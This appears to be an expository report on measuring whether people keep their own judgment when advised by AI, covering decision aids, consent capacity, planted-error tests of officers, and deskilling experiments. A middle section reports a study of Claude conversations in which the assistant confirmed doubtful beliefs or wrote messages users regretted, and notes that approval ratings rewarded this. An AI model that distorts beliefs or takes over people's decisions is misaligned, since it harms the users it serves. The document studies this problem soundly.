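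The statistical method weighs all the goals together, but it learns the weights from the treatments patients received, so it shows whether a patient got what people with similar goals usually get. If a hospital operated on 90 percent of its patients without regard to their goals, the model would predict surgery for everyone and report 90 percent concordance. In the survey by Sepucha and colleagues, 61 percent of the 382 patients had had surgery, so a model that ignored their goals could have reported 61 percent concordance by predicting surgery for everyone. The score still seems meaningful, since patients whose treatment matched the model's prediction were more confident in their decision and regretted it less.

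Other researchers write the rules themselves. *Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions* counted any treatment as matching a man's values if he said that no side effect influenced him a lot. If he said that side effects other than bowel problems did, only active surveillance (monitoring the cancer without treating it yet) counted as a match. A man who feared incontinence but feared cancer more would therefore count as choosing against his values if he had surgery.

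The measured rate of agreement between choices and values can depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Developing an Assessment of Contraceptive Preferences in Botswana* compared the method clinicians provided or recommended with the one that best fitted each woman's preferences. For 57 women who wanted more children, the two agreed 7 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 28 percent when the researchers also accepted the second-best method. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for patients with depression* used the midpoints of two attitude scales as cut-offs and found that 38.2 percent of patients intended to choose a treatment that fitted their goals. Different cut-offs could have given a different figure for the same patients.

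This matters most when the rule differs between the groups being compared. Yılmaz and colleagues found more concordance among people who had compared pairs of imaginary treatments than among people who had not. But the researchers predicted the first group's choices from a calculated score and the second group's from a ranking, so the change of method may explain part of the difference. The exercise did not make people feel any clearer about their values.

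### What decision aids achieve

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options with their benefits and harms and helps patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled 209 trials covering 107,698 people and 71 decisions. It compared decision aids with usual care, which could include general information.

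| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials pooled | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate view of the risks | 94% more likely | 25 | High |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 75% more likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

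If 40 of 100 patients made informed choices that fitted their values under usual care, a 75 percent increase would mean that 70 of 100 did so with a decision aid, with a plausible range of about 58 to 85. The benefit is large, but the estimate comes from only a tenth of the trials.

*Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2015) analyzed trials from an earlier edition and found uneven results. On average, patients chose in line with their values 38.2 percent of the time without a decision aid and 49.5 percent with one, but the rate without an aid ranged from 12.2 to 67 percent across trials. The eight trials that used Marteau's measure showed a benefit when pooled, while three that used other methods showed no significant benefit.

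The table's most relevant row on who decided is the one about leaving the decision to the clinician. Decision aids seem to make patients more active, and consultations in which clinicians used them took only a minute and a half longer. But a patient can take an active part and still adopt whatever the doctor suggests, and some patients would rather the doctor decided. Researchers measure that preference with the Control Preferences Scale, originally five cards showing different roles for patients to rank by preference.

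### Capacity to consent

Doctors also have to judge whether a patient can decide at all. In 1988, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that many clinicians still assess to judge this.

- **Understanding.** The warehouse worker can explain what the surgeon would do, what might go wrong and what the alternatives are. Teach-back checks this.
- **Appreciation.** He accepts that these facts apply to him.
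- **Reasoning.** He can compare the options and work out what each would mean for his life.
- **Expressing a choice.** He can say what he wants and keep to it long enough for the doctors to act on it.

The difference between understanding and appreciation decided a Tennessee case in 1978. Mary Northern, who was 72, had gangrene in both feet and refused amputation. She could talk sensibly about most things, but she insisted that her feet were black only from dirt. The court held that she lacked the capacity to decide about the amputation.

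A less extreme version of this problem is common. The warehouse worker might know that one patient in twenty loses some feeling in a leg, yet feel sure that it won't happen to him. He would pass a knowledge quiz, so an assessor checking how well he understood the advice should also ask what he thinks will happen to him.

Capacity doesn't require a wise choice, and English law explicitly states that an unwise decision doesn't prove someone lacks it. A patient can also have all four abilities and not use them to decide, as when he says "whatever you think, doctor" and signs the form. A capacity assessment can therefore show that a patient was able to decide, but not that he made the decision himself.

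### A perfect match without a decision

Suppose an AI adviser has read ten years of the warehouse worker's messages and can predict which treatment he would choose after a month of careful thought. It recommends physiotherapy, and he agrees without thinking about it. If the prediction is right, the choice fits his values. An adviser that predicted correctly for every patient and got the same agreement would reach 100 percent concordance, twice the average rate for patients with decision aids in Munro and colleagues' analysis. A hospital that chose its advisers by concordance alone would therefore pick one that made patients' decisions for them.

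*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* reports that 91.1 percent of patients who used an AI-enabled decision aid received treatment that matched their preferences, compared with 76 percent of those given only educational material. Patients who used the aid also regretted their decisions less six to nine months later. These are good outcomes, but they don't show whether the patients weighed what the aid told them or simply followed it.

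Defenders of concordance could answer that it was meant to protect people from treatment they don't want, not to show who decided. It does that reasonably well. If the warehouse worker says that avoiding surgery matters most to him and his name is on the operating list, someone should ask him why. But even a mismatch doesn't prove that someone else decided, since he may have chosen the operation himself in a panic about losing his job.

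The values may also come from the adviser. Sepucha and colleagues asked patients about their goals a median of 11 months after the decision. In the trial with hip and knee patients, participants received the Danish-language questionnaire a week after the consultation. In the experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues, the group without an exercise ranked their values after stating which treatment they preferred. A patient whose surgeon talked him into an operation may have adopted the surgeon's priorities by the time he is asked about his own. He would report them sincerely, and researchers would record a match. Historical theories of autonomy raise the same doubt about Ines's view of fraud.

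An assessor can reduce this problem by recording the principal's values before the advice, as with the initial judgment, and again afterwards. Suppose the warehouse worker rates the importance of avoiding surgery at 8 before the advice and 3 after it. If he used to believe that one operation in ten went badly wrong and has learned that the figure is one in a hundred, he probably cares about the same things as before and is better informed about them. If the adviser told him nothing new but kept calling his reluctance "fear", the change looks more like the result of pressure.

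This won't work for everyone. Someone who has never faced a serious operation may have no settled view to record, and may need the consultation to form one. The assessor can then only look at how the adviser helped the patient form it, for example whether it asked what he hoped to be able to do in a year or told him what a sensible person would want.

### Signs of lost judgment in conversations with Claude

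People now bring decisions about their health, money and relationships to AI systems without any decision aid or consent form. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked for Anthropic.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Its example is someone who must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she could have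 it write her public comment, then send the comment even though it doesn't express her position.

Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each of these harms. For beliefs, they checked whether the assistant confirmed or supplied doubtful claims. For value judgments and actions, they checked whether the user handed over moral judgments or decisions in which values were at stake. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its ratings on a test set fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

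| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

Each severe category thus occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even so, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

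The two columns of figures are not directly comparable, because the search for actual harm also covered conversations with moderate potential. Potential for disempowerment doesn't always lead to actual harm. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions could disempower him, but doesn't if she does what he thinks is best for himself. Someone who sends a breakup message that Claude wrote may also have said exactly what she wanted to say. But harm can also go undetected. A user who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude, and Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

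In one group of about 50 cases, users returned after sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many had regretted it immediately. The researchers paraphrase them as saying "it wasn't me" and that they should have listened to their own intuition. Regret is fairly good evidence that an action didn't fit a person's values, but people who never discover the problem won't feel it. Most users who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories about people around them, kept expressing those beliefs instead of regret.

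User approval is an even worse guide. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was still above average where there were signs that a user had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs of actual harm to value judgments or actions, probably because those signs often include regret. People who choose to leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, a company that trained an assistant only to earn approval could reward it for taking over people's judgment.

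Sharma and colleagues don't think deferring to an assistant is harmful in itself. Children rightly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else take charge. On their account, deference disempowers a person only if it leads to false beliefs, value judgments that aren't her own or actions that go against her values. They say the same about lost skills. Someone with GPS doesn't need to be able to navigate by the stars to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on it.

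This is convincing for navigation, but less so for a benefits officer who forgets how to read medical evidence, because she needs that skill to see whether a claim is sound. The argument about deference also depends on judging people by how well their beliefs and actions turn out. By that standard, the warehouse worker who accepts a perfect prediction of his own choice is not disempowered. That may be right, and he may be happy with his physiotherapy, but his own judgment still didn't settle the choice to have it.

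## Testing whether the principal catches the adviser's mistakes

Two people may make the same decisions when their adviser is right, even if one assesses each case and the other simply follows the recommendation. The adviser's mistakes can show the difference, because the person who assesses the case may notice an error that the other will repeat.

Rejecting bad advice is evidence of judgment only if the person also accepts good advice. Officer C, a new colleague, distrusts software. When the adviser disagrees with her, she accepts its recommendation about one time in four, more or less at random. She rejects 15 of its 20 wrong recommendations, more than Officer A or Officer B, but also 30 of the 40 right ones. Her first decisions may well be her own, but her rejections add no evidence of that, because they don't depend on whether the advice is right.

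### Telling good advice from bad

Two rates describe how an officer handles disagreements with the adviser:

- **Correct acceptance** is the share of cases in which she switches, out of all disagreements where the adviser is right.
- **Correct rejection** is the share in which she keeps her own decision, out of all disagreements where the adviser is wrong.

Officer A accepts 85 percent of the correct recommendations and rejects 45 percent of the wrong ones. Officer B accepts 75 percent of the recommendations, whether they are right or wrong.

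Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of habit. *Beyond AI advice* gives the formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of right recommendations the officer accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong ones she accepts. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.85) is about 1.04. *d′* measures discrimination. It is 0 if the officer cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart. *c* measures bias, and it is negative if she tends to accept recommendations and positive if she tends to reject them.

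To calculate final accuracy, suppose each officer initially agrees with the adviser on 140 of 200 claims, and 126 of those shared decisions are correct.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts when the adviser is right (40 claims) | 34 | 30 | 10 |
| Rejects when the adviser is wrong (20 claims) | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
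| Final accuracy (200 claims) | 84.5% | 80.5% | 75.5% |

The adviser alone would get 83 percent of the claims right, and each officer alone would get 73 percent right. So all three officers do better with advice than without it, including the two who can't tell when it is wrong. Only Officer A, with advice, does better than the adviser alone. The agency would make fewer mistakes if Officer B copied every recommendation than it does when he overrules a quarter of them at random.

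Neither rate covers the 14 claims on which the officer and the adviser start with the same wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments that count such cases as over-reliance and ten that leave them out, since agreement from the start doesn't show that the advice had any influence. Leaving them out seems right when scoring an officer's response to advice, but an agency should still count them somewhere, because 14 claimants received a wrong decision.

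### Planting the errors

In daily work, the agency seldom knows which recommendations are wrong. To test how officers respond to errors, it can plant some in the adviser's recommendations on archived claims, with the same precautions as for reversed recommendations. Unlike the reversals, these errors should resemble the ones the adviser really makes.

1. Besides the errors, include claims on which officers often disagree at first with a correct recommendation. Without those, the agency could measure only rejection, and Officer C would come out on top.
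2. Copy real mistakes, for example from successful appeals. The adviser may have overlooked the date of an examination or applied a rule that Parliament had repealed. Write the reasons as fluently as it usually does, because an absurd recommendation tests only whether the officer is awake.
3. Check that the file contains what an officer needs to catch the error.
4. Keep errors about as common as they normally are, which for this adviser is about one claim in six.
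5. Tell officers when they join that the agency runs such tests, but not when, or on which files.
6. Record each decision before and after the officer sees the recommendation, and show her the results afterwards.

Experimenters usually plant far more errors than this. The chatbot in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues was nearly always wrong. That many errors would make officers wary, as would too many reversed recommendations.

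The small number of errors is a bigger problem. Officer A rejected 9 of 20, so the 95 percent interval for her true rejection rate is about 26 to 66 percent. If she had rejected 45 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 36 and 55 percent. Her *d′* could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6, and Officer B's from −0.7 to 0.7. The agency therefore has fair evidence that Officer A can tell good advice from bad, but not that she does it better than Officer B.

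Collecting 100 usable errors for one officer takes a long time because officers start out agreeing with some of the adviser's errors. The adviser was wrong on 34 of the 200 claims, and each officer disagreed at first on only 20 of those. At that rate, the agency would have to plant about 170 errors per officer, which takes more than a year at three a week. It could pool results from 20 officers and finish in three weeks, but the result would describe the office and not any one officer.

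### How people do in experiments

In *Beyond AI advice*, Julian Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and members of the public trying to spot faked videos. People adopted the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing groups.

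People avoided most of the AI's errors because they ignored most of its advice. Their correct rejection rate was 80 percent, compared with Officer A's 45, but the two averages correspond to a *d′* of only about 0.4, less than half of hers, and a bias of about 0.6 towards rejection. If the agency's officers behaved like this, they would get 78 percent of claims right, five points fewer than the adviser alone. Explanations didn't reliably help people tell right advice from wrong.

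Warnings can produce the same kind of suspicion. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test and guess the number of beans in a jar. Everyone first answered alone, then saw a language model's advice, which the researchers had randomly made right or wrong. The table gives the results for the logic questions.

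| Form of the advice | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer with reasons | 66% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasons without a stated answer | 58% | 63% |
| Reminder to verify the answer | 71% | 56% |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both led people to reject more wrong advice. People also seem to have accepted less of the right advice, although chance could explain those drops. Neither change clearly made them better at telling right advice from wrong. The reminder did, but only on the logic questions. An agency that judged a warning label only by how many errors officers rejected would overrate it.

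Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found much less resistance to faulty advice. They gave people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. One group of 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. This group consulted it on about half the puzzles and followed 92.7 percent of its accurate answers and 79.8 percent of its faulty ones. They were also more confident overall than a group without the chatbot (77 percent compared with 65), and those who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

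In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42 percent of the adviser's faulty answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed more of the accurate ones, 92 percent compared with 88 percent. So they had become better at telling accurate answers from faulty ones, as well as more suspicious. Since the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

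In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that feedback made a clear difference. People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one never did. On the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the person. The researchers told people that the chatbot might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

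In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot was arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows how often it talked people out of the right one.

| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

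The difference in the bottom row could be chance, so a chatbot's record had no clear effect on how often people without feedback followed it. They had noticed something, because in the second experiment they rated the helpful chatbot as wrong less often than the unhelpful one. But they followed both about equally on the fifth question.

They could also spot some individual errors. During the first four conversations without feedback, chatbots that disagreed with people persuaded them 81 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 48 percent when arguing for a falsehood. That corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.9, the same as Officer A's. Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result replicates, people can reject about half of an adviser's errors and still rely on it as much as before. An officer might do well at catching planted errors and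 still trust a system that had started to fail, which is a good reason to show her the results.

### Why people follow advice so much more in some studies

People adopted 34 percent of correct opposing advice in one set of studies and followed 80 percent of faulty answers in another, by Shaw and Nave, but these figures measure different things. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before people consulted the chatbot, so nobody knows how many changed their minds. The faulty answer was also the one that comes to mind first, and people without the chatbot got fewer than half the puzzles right. The 80 percent, like an agreement fraction, therefore includes many answers that people would have given anyway. It also leaves out everyone who chose not to ask the chatbot. People who had not committed to an answer may also have been less careful, since recording one first can reduce reliance on bad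 advice.

People were also harder to win over when they were more confident. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, average confidence on the fifth question was just over 20 on a scale of 100, and the chatbot won people over 84 percent of the time. In the third experiment, where average confidence was 95, it did so in 42 percent of conversations.

It did so in only 17 percent of cases when people saw one line naming the answer instead of having a conversation. Most of the AI systems in *Beyond AI advice* gave people little more than a label or a probability, so it isn't surprising that they changed fewer minds. An agency that replaces a risk score with a chatbot should test its officers again, even if the chatbot makes no more mistakes than the score did.

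### When the adviser is far better than the principal

Suppose the supplier improves the adviser until it is wrong in only 6 of 60 disagreements. Officer A still accepts 85 percent of right recommendations and rejects 45 percent of wrong ones. Although her judgment is as good as before, she would now settle about 49 of the 60 claims correctly, while an officer who copied the adviser would settle 54. With her level of skill, overruling the adviser improves the results only if the adviser is wrong in more than a quarter of disagreements.

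As the adviser improves further, the remaining errors may be ones that no officer could catch. It then seems unfair to treat a missed error as a sign that an officer isn't using her own judgment.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) helps with part of this by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, including the person's first answer and the AI's, and who chooses between the two answers as well as anyone could. It splits the gap between them into two losses, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from following it in the wrong cases. Officers A and B both switch in 45 of 60 disagreements. If they disagree with the adviser on the same claims, the first loss is the same for both, and the whole four-point difference in their accuracy comes from the second.

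By this standard, an error counts against an officer only if the information she had could have revealed it. If the file contains no trace of the warehouse worker's second fall, even the ideal decision-maker would miss it. But the ideal decision-maker also has unlimited skill, so the standard might fault a benefits officer for missing an error that only a radiologist could spot from a scan in the file.

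A fairer comparison is with ordinary colleagues, so the agency can give the same claims to 20 officers who see no recommendation. If 18 of them decide a claim correctly and Officer B gets it wrong after seeing a bad recommendation, the advice has probably displaced a judgment he was able to make. If only 3 of the 20 get it right, the agency learns little about him from his mistake. In the puzzle experiment, which included a similar comparison, people without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right, while people who had a faulty one available got only 31.5 percent right. Some people in the second group must have been able to solve puzzles that they got wrong when using the chatbot.

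The remaining errors really are beyond the principal's ability to catch. Missing them is no fault, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring may be the best policy. In one data set in *Beyond AI advice*, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so they would have done better to accept more of its advice. But an officer who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones on some kind of claim, and defers whenever the adviser disagrees, has still left those claims to the adviser, so the agency shouldn't tell claimants that an officer assessed their claims.

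A principal who knows less than the adviser overall may still know more about one part of the decision. A minister may be unable to check an economic forecast, but she should notice if the recommendation assumes she wants to cut spending when she has promised not to. A tester should plant errors in the part of the advice such a principal is competent to judge.

### Checks for principals who cannot judge the content

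People who can't assess a recommendation directly can look for indirect signs that it is wrong.

Checking whether the adviser gives consistent answers, for example by rewording the question, can expose careless mistakes but not mistakes it makes every time. Jones and colleagues noticed that their chatbots struggled to defend some false answers coherently, so a longer conversation may expose a few more mistakes.

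Checking sources takes more effort but comes closer to judging the claim. An officer who can't read a scan can still open the radiologist's report and see whether it contains what the adviser claims. She will catch inventions and misquotations this way, but not necessarily omissions, such as the missing examination date in Tom's case. The experiments provide little evidence of how well this check works, because Bo and colleagues asked people not to consult other sources, and Jones and colleagues excluded those who admitted doing so.

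An adviser's good track record is weak evidence for an unusual claim, and it may make the adviser's errors harder to catch. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, chatbots that had been right four times in a row persuaded 96 percent of people to accept a false answer, compared with 71 percent for chatbots that had been right only half the time. People also need to learn the record from outside the conversation, since those without feedback didn't adjust their reliance to the chatbot's record. Benefits officers get such feedback slowly, mostly through appeals.

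Another option is to involve a second person. *Beyond AI advice* recommends that a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues calculated how this procedure would have performed by pairing answers people had already given. It would have been about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and would have needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

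The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who saw the advice, because people working alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The gain came from the more common cases in which the AI was right. In those cases, the second person sided with it 71 percent of the time, twice as often as people who had to change their own minds.

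Nobody learns to recognise bad advice under this arrangement, because nobody sees any. But it suits an agency that owes each claimant an officer's assessment, because at least one officer must have reached the final decision without knowing what the adviser recommended.

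## Taking the adviser away

Years of work with an adviser may have made an officer better or worse at judging claims alone. The direct way to find out is to take the adviser away and give her new claims.

A person's performance without the adviser shows how much competence she has kept, but it can't by itself show who made an earlier decision. Hanna may read medical evidence very well when she opens a file, and if so, she would score highly with the adviser switched off. But she never opened the warehouse worker's file. Officer A might do badly alone because she would miss things like the physiotherapist's note on page 40, even though she weighed that note herself once the adviser pointed it out.

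### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates what an AI tool contributes while people use it from what it leaves behind. The setting is fact-checking, where people judge whether claims they read online are true, but the two formulas suit any repeated judgment:

transfer effect = E[*L*(*c*) − *L*(*k*)]

removal cost = E[*N*(*c*, with the tool) − *N*(*c*, without it)]

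*L* is a person's accuracy on new cases without the tool, some time after practice. It depends on how she practised, where *c* is practice with the tool and *k* is whatever the comparison group did instead. *N* is her accuracy on new cases straight after practice. E is the average over people and cases.

Suppose the agency trains new officers in four groups, with these invented results.

| Training | Accuracy with the adviser, straight after | Accuracy without it, straight after | Removal cost | Accuracy alone, two weeks later |
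|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a strong adviser that explains the evidence | 92% | 75% | 17 points | 74% |
| Claims with a weak adviser that only names an option | 68% | 64% | 4 points | 62% |
| Claims with no adviser | | | | 70% |
| Unrelated work | | | | 62% |

The transfer effect, measured against officers who practised alone, is +4 points for the strong adviser and −8 for the weak one. The strong adviser also has the higher removal cost, so a manager who looked only at that cost would get rid of the adviser that officers learned more from. Trattner points out that, despite its name, the removal cost doesn't measure dependence or lost skill. If the supplier improved the model overnight, the removal cost would rise even though the officers' own skill hadn't changed.

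The officers with the weak adviser ended up level with the group that did unrelated work, so their −8 doesn't mean that they got worse either. They seem to have learned nothing, while colleagues who practised alone learned something. An agency that compared them only with the unrelated-work group would find no harm and would overlook what they could have learned in the same hours.

### Running the test

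The agency should use archived claims here too.

1. Have every officer decide a first set of claims alone.
2. Assign officers at random to practise with the adviser, to practise on the same claims with the same feedback but no AI, or to do unrelated work for the same length of time.
3. To measure the removal cost, give half the adviser group some further claims straight afterwards, and let chance determine for each claim whether the adviser is available. The other half should skip this step, because it is extra practice.
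4. Wait a week or two. If the agency wants to know about the effects of daily use, it should test again after several months.
5. Test everyone on new claims, with the adviser and all similar tools barred. An officer who opens a chatbot on her phone has only changed advisers. Decide beforehand whether officers may use the rule book or search the web.
6. Include some claims that resemble the practice ones and some that need the same reasoning about a different illness.

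Reusing old claims would test memory, and testing without a delay can pick up tiredness or a method that officers forget within days. The agency should also decide in advance the largest difference it would ignore. If that is five points, it can call two groups equal only when the whole margin of error around the difference between them lies within five points of zero. A difference that is not statistically significant may just mean that too few officers took part.

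Trattner's own experiment on health claims shows how easily such a study falls short. In it, 552 American adults practised either with an AI system or with sources alone, and 474 returned about eight days later to judge new claims. In that later session, the AI group was right 19 to 28 percentage points more often with the assistant than without it. But they always had it for the first four claims and never for the last four, so fatigue could account for part of the gap. The experiment also had no group without practice, so it is unclear whether anyone learned anything.

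### Experiments that found a loss

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known randomised experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students revised a maths topic, practised, and then sat a closed-book exam. Some classes practised with only textbooks and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and it gave hints instead of answers.

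| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no significant difference) |

Bastani and colleagues think the chatbot did more harm as a crutch than by misleading students, although its answers were right only about half the time. When its reasoning on a practice problem was faulty, students did worse on that problem, but not clearly worse on the matching exam question. The study compared their exam scores with those of classmates who had practised alone, so it shows that they learned less than those classmates, not that they lost skill they already had. Because the exam came in the same session as the practice, it also doesn't show whether the difference lasted into the following month.

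In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people work through a series of problems with or without GPT-5. They gave GPT-5 the correct solution to every problem, so chatbot errors can't explain the results. They then removed it without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone, which they could skip.

| Experiment | People | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
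|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers, so more weak solvers stayed in that group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone alone at the start. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

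In that second experiment, when people later worked alone, those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well at the start. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task.

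Motivation matters here because nobody earned more for a correct answer and people could skip questions without penalty. How often they skipped is therefore a reasonable sign of persistence but a poor guide to what someone could do if she had to answer, as when an officer can't skip a claimant. Liu and colleagues also tested people within minutes of removing the AI, and acknowledge that the effect may not last.

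The most worrying loss for a principal would be the skills she needs to check the adviser. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions to reduce the effect on scores of syntax errors, which a developer can easily correct with an AI query or a web search.

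Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that developers with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those without it, and did especially badly on questions about errors. They hadn't finished significantly faster either, partly because some spent so long writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without the assistant learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

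Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted its users into six patterns. In three of them, people worked to understand the code, for example by asking for explanations or sticking to conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, people relied on the assistant to write or fix the code, and averages ranged from 24 to 39 percent. About 26 people were spread over the six patterns, so each average comes from a handful of developers.

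In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) instead varied the score penalty for getting help. Their 124 participants put six objects in order from a set of clues, and some could give up part of a point to have an AI tell them where one object belonged. Between the first and last unaided rounds, people with no AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, people with a high penalty by 1.66 and people with a low penalty by 1.32. The evidence that the groups really differed is weak. However, people who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help tended to improve more, while how often they asked was not associated with improvement. An agency could apply this by having officers work on a claim for ten minutes before the adviser appears.

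### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

The picture would be simple if every study came out this way, but several don't.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Some students broke the rules during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains only a modest part of the gain. This is one of the few experiments with a proper delay, but the later test was on the same topic, so it measured what students remembered and understood rather than whether they had become better at learning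 new topics.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from their boss, some with the help of AI. AI improved the replies a lot, especially those of people with less education, and closed about three-quarters of the gap between the two education groups. Then everyone answered questions without AI. People who had used it did no worse than the rest, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on and its causes, so they were closer to asking an officer to explain a decision than to giving her new claims. It is still informative that people did much better on these questions if they had combined heavy use of AI with sustained effort of their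 own.

Trattner also cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues on a task in which people make a series of decisions as the situation changes. AI helped while it was available, and afterwards the researchers detected neither lost skill nor any lasting benefit.

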